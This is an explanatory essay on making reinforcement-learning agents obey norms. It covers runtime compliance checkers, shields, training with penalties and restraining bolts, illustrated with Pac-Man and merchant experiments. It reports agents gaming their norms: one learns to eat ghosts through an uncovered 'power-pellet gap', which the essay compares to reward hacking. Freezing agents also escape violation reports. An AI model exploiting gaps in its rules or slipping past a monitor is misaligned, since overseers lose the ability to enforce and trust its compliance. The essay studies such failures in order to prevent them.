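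Constitutive norms raise a similar difficulty, because the formula has to list everything that counts as the forbidden act. Neufeld and colleagues wrote a program that generates the formula automatically. It runs the deontic theorem prover on every possible set of labels and excludes the sets in which a norm is broken. This handles most systems with exceptions, conflicts and constitutive norms, but the number of sets doubles with each added label. The formula also no longer shows which norm excludes which situation.

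Actions were also hard to forbid, because the labels in their model describe only states. To forbid the merchant from cutting down a tree, they had to forbid the change from "at a tree" to "at cut wood". The same formula would stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already had cut wood in it. This problem comes from their translation and need not affect all shields. Alshiekh and colleagues include actions in their formulas, as in the valve rule.

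Contrary-to-duty obligations are harder to repair. Neufeld and colleagues trace the pacifist merchant's two failures under temporal logic to two definitions of compliance:

- **Full compliance** requires the merchant to obey every norm. The formula reduces to $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{at\_danger}$, which keeps the merchant at home. The duty to negotiate adds nothing, because it applies only after a violation that the formula has already ruled out.
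- **Weak compliance** accepts a violation if the merchant fulfils the duty that follows from it. Now the ban on danger adds nothing. The formula requires only that a merchant in danger give up its goods, so it permits the path through both dangerous areas.

They prove that one of the two norms drops out in this way quite generally when a duty has a contrary-to-duty obligation. They suggest that a more expressive logic, or training with several objectives, might achieve full compliance where possible and weak compliance elsewhere.

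### Foresight without temporal logic

The backward computation needs only a model and a way to tell which actions break a norm in each state, so it does not depend on temporal logic. The supervisor could judge the actions in every state before the agent starts, and a program could then compute the safe region from those judgements. For the car at J, this would give the same result as the shield, and the norms could stay in defeasible deontic logic with their exceptions and definitions.

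It would not be enough for the merchant, however. The merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area, so every state before that area from which it sets out for the market lies outside the safe region. The computation doesn't distinguish a trip through one dangerous area from a trip through two. To do so, the program would have to calculate the fewest violations that could still follow from each state. It could then accept the violation in the first area and still send the merchant around the second.

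## What does correcting the agent only at the last moment cost?

Obeying a norm can make an agent do worse at its task, however well it plans. For example, a car that is not allowed on a private road has to take a slower route. Online compliance checking adds a second loss in performance, because the agent plans without the norms and the supervisor steps in only when the agent is about to break one.

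Suppose the road R is two-way, so that the car can lawfully turn round at the barrier, which is 4 minutes from the junction. As before, the trip takes 6 minutes through the private road and 15 by way of L. A car that took the ban into account from the start would choose L and arrive after 15 minutes. The supervised car drives to the barrier, turns round, drives back and then takes L, which takes $4 + 4 + 15 = 23$ minutes. Compared with the 6-minute trip, the ban adds nine minutes and the late correction adds another eight, or more if the barrier is further from the junction.

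Neufeld uses this kind of detour to explain why a supervised agent does worse at its task than it needs to. The eight minutes are also a favourable outcome, because a car with fixed Q-values would keep returning to R.

### Trained in one environment, operated in another

In the dissertation, Neufeld attributes the second drawback to the agent learning its policy in one MDP, $\mathcal{M}$, and then operating in another, $\mathcal{M}'$, for which the policy was not trained. $\mathcal{M}'$ has the same states and rewards as $\mathcal{M}$, but in each state $s$ it offers only the actions in $A_{\mathcal{N}}(s)$.

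Let $V^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ and $V^*_{\mathcal{M}'}$ be the highest total reward that any policy can expect in each MDP, and let $V^{\pi_{\mathcal{N}}}$ be what the supervised agent can expect. The whole loss then splits into two parts:

$$V^*_{\mathcal{M}} - V^{\pi_{\mathcal{N}}} = \underbrace{(V^*_{\mathcal{M}} - V^*_{\mathcal{M}'})}_{\text{cost of the norms}} + \underbrace{(V^*_{\mathcal{M}'} - V^{\pi_{\mathcal{N}}})}_{\text{cost of late correction}}$$

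For the car, this is $17 = 9 + 8$ minutes.

The second part would be zero if the agent's highest-rated remaining action were always the best one available in $\mathcal{M}'$. Often it isn't, because the Q-values of the remaining actions also count rewards that the supervisor will later put out of reach. In an invented example, a scared ghost is just north of Pac-Man. Going west leads round a corner to the same ghost, and going east leads to a row of food pellets:

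| Move | Learned Q-value | Part that comes from eating the ghost | Value without the ghost | Allowed now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 180 | 150 | 30 | no |
| West | 120 | 100 | 20 | yes |
| East | 80 | 0 | 80 | yes |

The supervisor removes north, and the agent goes west, because 120 is more than 80. When the agent comes round the corner, the supervisor blocks it again. East was the best lawful move, but the agent has only one number for each move and can't subtract the ghost's contribution from it.

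Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an agent with the supervisor could follow "near-optimal learned policies". By 2024, Neufeld had concluded that behaviour under the check is no longer optimal. How far it falls short depends on the environment and the norms. In the Pac-Man tests, the results ranged from no visible loss of wins to a loss of nearly all of them.

### A thousand games in a small maze

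The worst result under the plain ban on eating ghosts comes from a miniature version of the game. It has a grid of 5 by 3 cells, 11 food pellets, and one ghost and one power pellet in opposite corners. This maze is small enough for ordinary Q-learning, with a separate value for each state and action. Neufeld trained the agent over 9,000 games without norms, then tested it over 1,000 games with the check and 1,000 without:

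| | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| With the check | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |

The agent complied perfectly and lost about 416 points per game. Some of this is simply the bonus for eating ghosts, which the ban was bound to take away. Winning brings 500 points in this game, losing costs 500, and a ghost is worth 200, so the published averages are enough to separate the bonus from the rest (assuming that every game ended in a win or a loss):

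| Source of points | Without the check | With the check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eaten ghosts | 170.2 | 0 | −170.2 |
| Wins and losses | 185.0 | −34.0 | −219.0 |
| Food pellets minus time penalties | 86.5 | 59.2 | −27.3 |
| Total | 441.7 | 25.2 | −416.5 |

The forgone bonuses make up about 41 per cent of the loss. The other 59 per cent comes from worse play. Pac-Man lost more often, and probably left more pellets uneaten in the games it lost.

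An agent that had learned under penalties for violations, and then played with the same check, won 86.3 per cent of its games and scored 448.23 on average, while eating one ghost in a thousand games. So Pac-Man can still win most games under the ban, even though it can no longer get rid of a ghost that is in its way. This agent even scored slightly more than the unrestricted one, so the unrestricted agent hadn't found the best policy. (Neufeld says that the software made more than 9,000 training games impractical.) Judging by these results, late correction accounts for nearly all of the 416 points lost, including those that look like forgone bonuses, because a better plan would have made up for them elsewhere.

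A drop of 22 percentage points over batches of this size is far too large to be due to chance. But it comes from a single trained agent, and another training run might have produced a policy that the check affected less.

### Does a larger maze solve the problem?

In the regular maze, the hungry agent won about as often with the check as without it. Neufeld suggests that maze size explains the difference. A small maze has few safe places, so the agent has more chances at every step to make a fatal move. In a large maze, it usually has another good direction to take.

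That is plausible, but the agents in the two games also learned differently. In the small maze, the agent had learned a separate value for every situation, and those values can draw Pac-Man towards a scared ghost from several cells away. If the supervisor then keeps Pac-Man a step or two short of the ghost, he will still be close by when it becomes deadly again. This explanation for the losses is a guess, because Neufeld didn't trace how the lost games ended. In the regular maze, the agent uses a few general features and considers ghosts only when they are one step away. When the supervisor removes its first choice, the same features still lead it to food and away from danger.

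A further test counts against size as the whole explanation. Neufeld kept the regular maze and the hungry agent but added norms that placed certain cells off limits. The "cautious" norms forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets, so that no ghost would ever become scared. The "over-cautious" norms closed off whole regions of 3 by 4 cells around them:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
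|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on eating ghosts only | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 43 in 1,000 games |
| Cautious | 13.9% | 28.36 | 0 |
| Over-cautious | 0% | −174.95 | 0 |

The last row is weak evidence about late correction, because the closed regions contain food pellets that Pac-Man needs to win, so no agent could have won under those norms. Neufeld included the test to show that the supervisor enforces norms even when this makes the task impossible, and says people will want this in some applications and not in others.

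The cautious result is more informative because Pac-Man could still win those games. It doesn't need the power pellets, and in its best game it scored 1,340 of the 1,370 points available without eating ghosts. Yet it won 768 fewer games under the cautious norms than under the plain ban. These norms prevented 43 violations, so Pac-Man lost about 18 more games for each violation prevented.

Neufeld gives two reasons for the collapse. First, the closed cells create eight more places where a ghost can trap Pac-Man. A corridor with a power pellet in it becomes a dead end, and if a ghost comes up from behind, the supervisor blocks Pac-Man from escaping over the pellet. The norms themselves are partly the cause, although an agent that had learned under them could have stayed out of such corridors. Second, Pac-Man sometimes stops moving.

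### Freezing

The freezing follows from how the agent measures its distance to food. It counts the moves along the shortest route, whether or not the norms allow that route. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a power pellet directly to the east and a food pellet one cell beyond it. The only lawful way to the food is a long loop that starts to the west. For each action, the agent compares how far it would then be from the food:

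| Action | Moves left by the shortest route | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | no |
| Stop | 2 | yes |
| West | 3 | yes |

The supervisor removes east, and the highest-rated action left is Stop. On the next turn, only the ghosts have moved, so Pac-Man stops again. It stays there until a ghost comes close enough to change the ratings, and by then it may be too late to escape. Neufeld doesn't report how many of the lost games ended like this.

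Forbidding Pac-Man to stop wouldn't help. It would go one cell west, find that east was now both allowed and closer to the food, and come straight back. Robotics engineers have seen the same behaviour. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which a controller that took no account of its safety filter kept attempting unsafe actions, and the filter kept overriding it. The paper calls the resulting back-and-forth movement "chattering".

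A freeze is also hard to notice in the supervisor's records. Pac-Man breaks no rules while it stands still, so someone who read only the violation reports would see no problem.

The cautious norms hurt the agent's performance so much because they always apply. The ban on eating ghosts restricts Pac-Man only while a ghost is scared and nearby, and after a few moves the agent can usually carry on as before. Neufeld also tested vegetarian Pac-Man with a milder rule that kept it out of hazardous places only when a ghost was near. It won 90.1 per cent of 1,000 games with this rule and 89.3 per cent without it. A brief restriction has little effect on performance even if the agent has no plan for it, but a permanent one across the agent's preferred route can stop it for good.

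### Is the filter itself to blame?

Oh and colleagues prove that filtering need not reduce performance at all. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so that whatever action the agent proposes, it experiences the result of the action that the filter lets through. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in this filtered environment, and runs with the same filter afterwards, then it also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy:

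$$V^{\pi_{\text{exec}}}(s) \geq V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon$$

The proof assumes that the agent starts inside the largest possible safe region and that the filter blocks only actions that would leave it. The normative supervisor doesn't meet the second condition, because it lets agents reach deadlocks. The theorem still helps identify the source of the cost, which is adding a filter that was absent during training. Two other works on robot control reach the same conclusion from practice. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that adding a filter changes how a controller interacts with its environment, so the controller should train with the filter in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy then learns to avoid needless overrides.

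### What the separation is worth

Training with the filter ties the policy to the norms the filter enforced during training, which the Vienna group wanted to avoid. In the miniature maze, training a new policy takes another 9,000 games, while writing a new norm takes a few lines of text. Neufeld and colleagues add that people can change the rules while the agent is running, because the supervisor judges each action afresh. A shield computed beforehand would have to be recomputed after each change.

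Because the check leaves the policy unchanged, the agent also keeps skills that the current norms forbid. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost in the regular maze, an agent with the check needed no training in the new rule. It ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game, about as many as an agent without the check, and no orange ones. The supervisor can also be attached to an agent trained by someone else, and its proofs help diagnose a freeze once someone has noticed it.

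The trade looks reasonable for a delivery robot that works in several hospitals. Each hospital has its own rules, which change often, most corridors have an alternative, and a robot that stops and waits for help does little harm. Occasional detours are also less of a burden than retraining the robot for every building. The trade looks poor for a car on a motorway, where stopping is dangerous, or for any agent whose main route runs through something permanently forbidden. If the car's owner knows that the private road is always closed, it makes sense to put that fact in the route planner and keep the supervisor for rules that depend on the situation.

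An operator could run the existing agent under the new norms in a simulator before relying on the check. The cautious norms would have looked better than the plain ban on violation count alone, so the operator should also record how often the supervisor overrides the agent, how often the agent then stands still, and whether it still finishes its task.

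## Can foresight be added without a model of the environment?

A shield needs a model to work out where an action leads, and an agent trained by Q-learning usually has none. A person can instead write foresight into the norms, or the agent can learn it during training from what happens after each move. The researchers in Vienna have tried both.

### Extra norms against risky places

When vegetarian Pac-Man ate a blue ghost by reaching a power pellet at the same moment as the ghost, Neufeld responded with a further norm, named "avoid". It forbids Pac-Man to enter places marked as dangerous while a ghost is close to them. For a move north, the rule is:

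$$\mathit{dangerInNorthRange},\ \mathit{ghostNearDanger},\ \mathbf{O}(\neg\mathit{enterDanger}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{North}$$

The supervisor still examines one move at a time. The foresight is in the list of dangerous places, because whoever wrote it knew that a harmless step there could lead to an eaten ghost. Neufeld tested the norm on the hungry agent, first with 100 training games behind it and then with 250:

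| Games played | "Avoid" norm | Games won | Blue ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 94% | 1 |
| 100 | yes | 87% | 0 |
| 1,000 | no | 89.3% | 0 |
| 1,000 | yes | 90.1% | 0 |

In the smaller test, the agent ate only one ghost in 100 games without the norm, so the full compliance that Neufeld credits to the norm could easily have been chance. In the larger test, the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts even without the norm, so the norm had nothing to prevent. The results show that the norm does little harm, but not whether it works.

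Neufeld could write the norm only after learning how the ghost had been eaten. The dissertation therefore recommends preliminary tests with a poorly trained agent, because it gets into situations that a better-trained one avoids. These tests are sensible, but they reveal only the dangers that happen to occur in them. Some dangers also have no fixed location. Two scared ghosts can trap Pac-Man in almost any corridor, so a list of dangerous cells would have to include most of the maze.

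### Training with the check switched on

Late correction is costly because the agent learns without the check and then has to operate with it. The obvious remedy is to switch the check on during training too. Neufeld calls the resulting task a "sheltered MDP". It differs from the original only in its transition probabilities:

$$P_{sh}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } a \in A_{\mathcal{N}}(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

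In practice, the agent picks each training move from the supervisor's list. Neufeld tried this in the miniature maze, where an ordinary agent ate 0.851 ghosts per game and won 68.5 per cent of its games. Each row below comes from 1,000 games:

| Norms | Check in training | Check in operation | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on eating ghosts | no | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
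| Ban on eating ghosts | yes | yes | 80.5% | 417.41 | 0.138 |
| Ban on eating ghosts | yes | no | 54.8% | 223.44 | 0.478 |
| Ban, and power-pellet cell off limits | yes | yes | 81.2% | 400.60 | 0 |
| Ban, and power-pellet cell off limits | yes | no | 58.3% | 226.16 | 0.302 |

The agent with the check on throughout won far more games than the one with the check turned on only after training. But it also ate 138 ghosts, while the other agent ate none, and the supervisor reported no violations.

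Neufeld reviewed the games and found that the agent was using the power-pellet gap. It had learned to enter the pellet's cell at the same moment as the ghost, which no rule covered. The agent loses 500 points in an ordinary collision with a ghost but gains 200 in a collision on that cell. Because the check blocked the other ways of eating the ghost, this was the main way left to earn the bonus. Q-learning uses only rewards, whether or not they come through a gap in the rules, so each time this happened in training, it raised the value of the move and, over further games, of the moves leading up to it.

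In the earlier tests, the gap had led to violations only rarely and by accident. Training made them habitual, and Neufeld expects the same wherever an undetected violation is rewarded. Alcaraz's thesis describes a related problem called "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms. It compares this to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. The thesis's test settings include cases where the agent itself creates the conditions that switch a norm off.

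Neufeld then closed the gap by forbidding Pac-Man to enter the power-pellet cell. The agent ate no ghosts and won 81.2 per cent of its games. This fits the theorem on safety filters discussed earlier. The result in this small maze depended on a rule set without gaps, and Neufeld had found the gap only by watching an agent use it.

#### Why the check has to stay on

An agent trained this way still needs the check afterwards. In both tests without it, the agent ate hundreds of ghosts and won fewer than 60 per cent of its games.

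This happens because Q-learning starts every Q-value at zero and changes it only when the agent tries the action. If the check always blocks an action in some state, its value there stays at zero. Suppose a scared ghost is north of Pac-Man, and training has given west a value of −12, south −30 and stopping −14. North still has its initial zero, the highest value, so without the check Pac-Man goes north and eats the ghost. Training taught the agent nothing about eating the ghost, because the check always blocked that move.

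Starting every blocked action at a large negative value would fix this fault. But the agent would still face a different task from the one it had learned, and Neufeld attributes its poor play to this mismatch.

#### Why deadlocks undo the benefit

In the regular maze, sheltered training had almost no effect. The hungry agent ate 42 ghosts in 1,000 games when the check was on during both training and play, and 43 when it was on only during play. When the check was removed after training, the agent ate about 1,530, compared with 1,740 for an agent that had never trained with norms.

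Neufeld attributes this to normative deadlocks. In a deadlock, the agent eats a ghost and receives its 200 points, so training rewards the situations it should teach the agent to avoid. The agent's features probably add to the problem. It has one weight for scared ghosts nearby, so points earned in a deadlock also make scared ghosts more attractive everywhere else.

### Penalties that spread back to earlier moves

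Norm-guided reinforcement learning leaves all actions open during training and penalises those that break a norm. Neufeld introduced it in 2022, with the supervisor as judge. In the later version, which uses the set of violations $\mathit{viol}(s,a)$, the penalty function is:

$$R_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } \mathit{viol}(s,a) \neq \emptyset \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

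The agent keeps these penalties apart from its ordinary rewards and learns two Q-values for each action. $Q_x$ estimates the future reward for the task, and $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$ estimates the future penalties. To choose an action, the agent first keeps those with the highest $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$ and then takes the one among them with the highest $Q_x$:

$$\pi(s) \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in \mathit{norm}(s)} Q_x(s,a), \qquad \mathit{norm}(s) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in A(s)} Q_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a)$$

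Points for the task therefore matter only between actions that are equally good by the norms.

The road example shows how a penalty at the barrier can change a decision at the junction. Suppose the car already knows the travel times but starts with every $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$ at zero. To keep the arithmetic short, let the learning rate be 1 and the discount factor 0.9, and let the car explore only by following its own choices. When two actions have the same $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$, it prefers the faster route. Its first four trips are:

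| Trip | Route | Norms broken on the trip | Best $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$ at B | Best $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$ at R | $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$ of taking R at J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J, R, B, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | J, R, B, R, B, D | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | J, R, J, R, B, D | 2 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.81 |
| 4 | J, L, D | 0 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.81 |

On the first trip, the car drives through the private road and gets a penalty. On the second, it tries reversing at the barrier, because reversing still has a value of zero, and gets another penalty. Both actions at B now have a value of −1, so the next time the car drives from R to B, the value of that move becomes $0.9 \times (-1) = -0.9$. On the third trip, the car tries reversing out of R and gets a penalty for that too. When it then takes R again, the value of that choice becomes $0.9 \times (-0.9) = -0.81$. The long road L still has a value of zero, so the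 car takes L on the fourth trip.

The car had no map, and the algorithm used only moves that had actually happened. But the car broke a norm five times before it learned to comply.

#### How large the penalty should be

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are best by the norms. A penalty of −100 instead of −1 multiplies every $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$ by 100. Taking R then has a value of −81 and taking L still has a value of zero, so the ranking is the same. The designer therefore does not have to decide how many points a violation is worth.

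The size is irrelevant because the two objectives are ordered. Neufeld also tested a weighted sum, $Q_x + w\,Q_{\mathcal{N}}$, which requires finding a suitable weight $w$. At J, the trip via R is 9 minutes shorter, so the car takes L only if $0.81w > 9$, which requires a weight above about 11. If the barrier were 50 moves away and the travel times were the same, the weight would have to be above about 1,700. Neufeld relies on an earlier result that a suitable weight always exists if some policy is maximally compliant, and on a known algorithm for finding it.

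#### Results in the small maze

In the miniature maze, the ordering and the weighted sum led to the same policy. Without the check, the agent ate 0.142 ghosts per game, a sixth as many as an ordinary agent, and won 82 per cent of its games. With the check, it ate one ghost in 1,000 games.

Because the check can't prevent violations in a deadlock, the fall from 142 ghosts eaten to one suggests that nearly all of the 142 violations were avoidable. The agent probably had poor estimates for situations it had seldom met in training. The check corrected these errors at the last moment. The training, in turn, kept the agent from making plans that depended on eating ghosts, which the check would have blocked.

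The one remaining ghost came from the power-pellet gap. This agent could have earned 200 points there without a penalty, as the agent in the sheltered MDP did, yet it didn't learn to do so regularly. Neufeld doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that eating a power pellet with a ghost nearby often leads to penalties on the next few moves, which would have discouraged the manoeuvre. The method still doesn't prevent an agent from learning such habits, because the supervisor can't penalise a violation that its rules don't describe.

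Neufeld also checked that the penalties respect exceptions. With an added norm permitting Pac-Man to eat the ghost, a newly trained agent ate 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as an agent without norms.

#### Results in the regular maze

In the regular maze, where the agent has to estimate both Q-values from features, Pac-Man stood still at its starting point for the whole game under the strict ordering. Standing there carried no risk of a violation, and the ordering doesn't let any number of points outweigh even a small risk.

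The tables of the small maze probably avoided this because many actions there have a $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$ of exactly zero, so $Q_x$ determines the choice among them. Estimates built from weighted features are rarely exactly equal, so $Q_x$ hardly ever affects the choice.

The weighted sum did work in the regular maze. These are the results for the hungry features over 1,000 games each:

| Trained with penalties | Check in operation | Games won | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
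|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 90.7% | 23 | 20 |
| yes | no | 91.9% | 19 | 15 |
| yes | yes | 90.4% | 0 | 21 |

Neufeld concludes that training with penalties prevents violations better than the check does, but the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts eaten could be due to chance. Combining the two gives a clearer improvement, with 21 ghosts eaten instead of 43. The agents trained with penalties also had 300 training games, compared with 250 for the other agent. Since the check already blocks avoidable violations, the combination probably did better because the agent got trapped between two scared ghosts less often. Avoiding such traps takes foresight, which the check lacks and the agent learned without a model of the environment.

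The agent can learn only the distinctions that its features express, however. When Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost and retrained the agent, it ate only 18 blue ghosts in 1,000 games, because its features counted scared ghosts regardless of colour. With separate features for the two colours, it ate 813 blue and 20 orange ghosts. A supervised agent had needed no new training for the same permission. For this agent, a small change to the norms required new training and new features, and somebody had to notice that the old features were inadequate.

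### The merchant that fights

The penalty is the same for every violation, which causes trouble when a violation is unavoidable. When bandits attack the pacifist merchant in the dangerous area it cannot avoid, its two main options compare as follows:

| Action | Norms broken | Penalty | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unload | 1 (being in danger) | −1 | lost |
| Fight | 2 (being in danger, not negotiating) | −1 | kept |

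Fighting and unloading both end the attack, and the merchant can then follow the same route, so both actions have the same $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$. The merchant therefore chooses by $Q_x$, which favours keeping the goods. In Neufeld's test, the merchant trained with penalties took the correct route and went round the second dangerous area, but it fought the bandits instead of unloading. The duty to negotiate had no influence on the merchant, although the ordinary check had enforced this duty easily.

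This problem arises with contrary-to-duty obligations in general, because by the time one applies, the agent receives the full penalty whatever it does. Norms without such obligations don't cause it. For example, the environmentally friendly merchant learned to behave correctly.

Larger penalties for breaking more norms would seem to solve this, but Neufeld hesitates because the designer would again have to choose the amounts. If the penalty were −2 for fighting and −1 for unloading, one step that breaks two norms would count the same as two undiscounted steps that break one norm each, and the agent would apply this equivalence everywhere on the map, including in places nobody had considered.

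### Counting violations to break ties

Neufeld's solution, violation counting, leaves the penalty as it is and stores a second number. Whenever the supervisor judges an action during training, it also records how many norms the action breaks:

$$VC_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a) = |\mathit{viol}(s,a)|$$

The agent then chooses its action in three stages:

$$\begin{aligned}
A_{norm}(s) &= \operatorname{argmax}_{a \in A(s)} Q_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a)\\
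A_{viol}(s) &= \operatorname{argmin}_{a \in A_{norm}(s)} VC_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a)\\
A_{opt}(s) &= \operatorname{argmax}_{a \in A_{viol}(s)} Q_x(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

It keeps the actions with the fewest expected penalties over the whole run, narrows them down to those that break the fewest norms now, and then picks the one that is best for its task. It settles any remaining tie at random. For the merchant under attack, unloading and fighting both pass the first stage. The second stage eliminates fighting, because it breaks two norms and unloading breaks one. Counting violations adds no work for the theorem prover, because the supervisor already has to find them to assign the penalty.

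Neufeld trained merchants over 3,000 games on a new map. The merchant trained only with penalties fought the bandits, while the one that also counted violations unloaded its goods and then avoided the second dangerous area.

#### What Neufeld proves about it

The proof concerns the expected non-compliance count, the discounted number of steps on which the agent breaks a norm. Each such step brings a penalty of −1 and every other step brings 0. For any policy, the expected total of penalties is therefore the negative of this count:

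$$V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{N}} = -\,\mathrm{ENCC}(\pi)$$

A policy that maximises the left side also minimises the count. The three-stage rule does this because it always picks an action with the highest $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$.

This is why the agent applies $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$ first. If it started with how many norms each action breaks now, it would be as short-sighted as the ordinary check. Applying $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$ first lets it accept a violation now to prevent several later, as the merchant did on the map with four dangerous areas.

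The proof assumes that the agent has learned the correct $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$, which finite training doesn't ensure. It also covers the number of steps with a violation, not the number of norms broken. Suppose one action breaks five norms at once and leads to no further violations, while another breaks one norm now and leads to one more violation 30 moves later. With a discount factor of 0.9, their values are −1 and about −1.04, so the agent takes the action that breaks five norms. The violation count doesn't affect this choice because it only breaks exact ties.

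Learned compliance can also conflict with the check, although Neufeld recommends using them together. On that map, the check would keep the merchant out of the second area, so the merchant could not use the foresight it had learned. An operator who wants such trade-offs has to switch off the check, or at least let the learned policy overrule it there.

Violation counting has the same difficulty with large environments because it depends on the strict ordering. Under that ordering, Pac-Man never left its starting point in the regular maze, and Neufeld sees no obvious way to adapt violation counting.

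### Restraining bolts and norms about time

None of these methods handles a duty with a deadline, such as returning a library book by Friday, because the penalties come from a supervisor that checks only one moment at a time.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) replaces the theorem prover with automata that track each norm over time. The method uses restraining bolts, which De Giacomo and colleagues invented for safe reinforcement learning. A designer writes each requirement as a formula in a version of linear temporal logic for runs that end. A program turns the formula into an automaton, and the agent learns with the automaton's state added to its own.

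For the library book, an automaton might have the states "no book on loan", "book on loan" and "overdue". The agent's state then includes its location and whether it has a book to return. If setting off on a long trip with a book on loan regularly leads to a penalty on Friday, the Q-value of setting off in that state falls. Q-learning provides the foresight, as it does for the car, using the automaton's record of what has already happened.

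The researchers consider three kinds of obligation. Here $\beta$ is the condition that triggers the duty, $\alpha$ is what the agent must bring about, and $\delta$ is the deadline:

- A punctual obligation requires $\alpha$ at every moment when $\beta$ holds, such as wearing a helmet while cycling.
- A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep $\alpha$ true from the moment $\beta$ occurs until the deadline.
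- An achievement obligation requires $\alpha$ at least once between $\beta$ and the deadline, as with the library book.

#### Why rewarding compliance makes an agent stall

The original restraining bolt rewards the agent when it satisfies a formula. This backfires with norms because a rule such as "at a tree, do not extract wood" is satisfied at every step on which the agent is not at a tree, so the agent earns the reward just by being elsewhere. In the researchers' experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles.

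They show with a small map that changing the size of the reward may not help. The merchant starts in a dangerous area and can then pass a rock and a tree on its way to the market. Extracting a resource earns 50 points and delivering it earns 100. The merchant receives a reward $r$ for each step on which it keeps the rule about trees. It has three plans to choose from:

- It can obey the rule, taking only ore to the market.
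- It can break the rule once and deliver both ore and wood.
- It can stay in the dangerous area, trying to escape and failing. The run then lasts 15 steps instead of 10 and ends with a penalty of 50 points.

Breaking the rule costs the merchant one reward $r$ but brings in the points for the wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying is better only if:

$$r > 50 + 100 \times 0.9^6 \approx 103.1$$

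Staying put earns five extra rewards. Going to the market is better only if:

$$r < \frac{50 + 100 \times 0.9^8 + 50 \times 0.9^{13}}{0.9^8\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^4)} \approx 60.0$$

No reward meets both conditions, because any reward large enough to stop the merchant from taking wood would also keep the merchant from ever leaving.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reverse the scheme. Their formulas describe violations, and the agent receives a penalty when it commits one. Obeying a norm earns nothing, so a longer run brings no advantage. On the same map, if the penalty is subtracted from the points, any penalty above 103.1 makes obedience the best plan. Staying in the dangerous area then brings only the 50-point loss.

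The size of the penalty matters again, unlike under the strict ordering, because the merchant would be better off taking the wood if the penalty were below 103.1. In their case studies, the researchers report success with contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations over time.

Training no longer requires a theorem prover at each step, but each automaton adds to the number of states. Three automata with three states each can multiply that number by 27, and the agent needs experience of every state that matters. The paper also covers only norms that oblige, forbid or permit, so constitutive norms have to be worked into the formulas some other way.

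### What each remedy requires

The remedies place different demands on whoever uses them:

| Remedy | New training when the norms change? | Must the agent break norms to learn? | What the designer must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra norms | no | no | a list of the dangers |
| Training with the check on | yes | no, but deadlocks and gaps reward violations | rules without gaps, and a task without deadlocks |
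| Penalties | yes | yes | the rules, and features that express them |
| Penalties with violation counting | yes | yes | the rules, in a task small enough for a table |
| Restraining bolts | yes | yes | the formulas and the size of the penalties |

All of these methods depend on a correct set of rules. If a rule is missing, an agent that never trained with the check may occasionally commit the violation by accident, but an agent that trained under the faulty rules may have learned to seek it out.

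When an agent has to retrain on new norms, Neufeld suggests running the compliance check with those norms while the agent is still learning them. The check at least stops the old policy from committing avoidable violations.

Learned foresight also lacks the guarantee that a shield gives when its model is correct. A $Q_{\mathcal{N}}$ value is an estimate from past experience, and one ghost in 1,000 games is compatible with a true rate of about one in 200. The estimates are least reliable where the agent has never been. An untried action keeps its initial value of zero, which is also the value of perfect compliance, so the agent treats it as perfectly compliant. Neufeld notes the same flaw in the violation counts. A cautious shield, by contrast, blocks an action unless the model shows that it is safe.

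An agent that learns from penalties also needs a place where it can safely break the norms. Breaking them does no harm in Pac-Man, but nobody would let a real car drive through the private road until it learned not to. The car would have to train in a simulator, which is itself a kind of model. A simulator is often easier to obtain than the model a shield needs, because it only has to produce one next state for each action, while a shield's model must list every state that could follow. But if the simulator's map leaves out the barrier, the car will learn to take R.

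## Do rule checks on language-model agents have the same limit?

A language model can act as an agent if a program lets it use software tools, for example to read a file, send an email or book a flight. The model writes each tool call as text, and the program runs the call and returns the result. Several research groups have built checkers that inspect each call before it runs. Many use a record of earlier calls, which the Pac-Man supervisor lacked unless a programmer added one. But this record doesn't show where a call will lead, so a checker that has only the record has the same limit as the supervisor. Some recent systems also try to predict what will follow from a call.

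The Pac-Man supervisor had at most five moves to check, but nobody can list every email an agent might write, so a checker usually evaluates only the call the model has just proposed. If it blocks the call, the model has to propose another. The checker therefore can't recognise a normative deadlock by testing every available action, and the deadlock shows up only as a series of blocked calls.

### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

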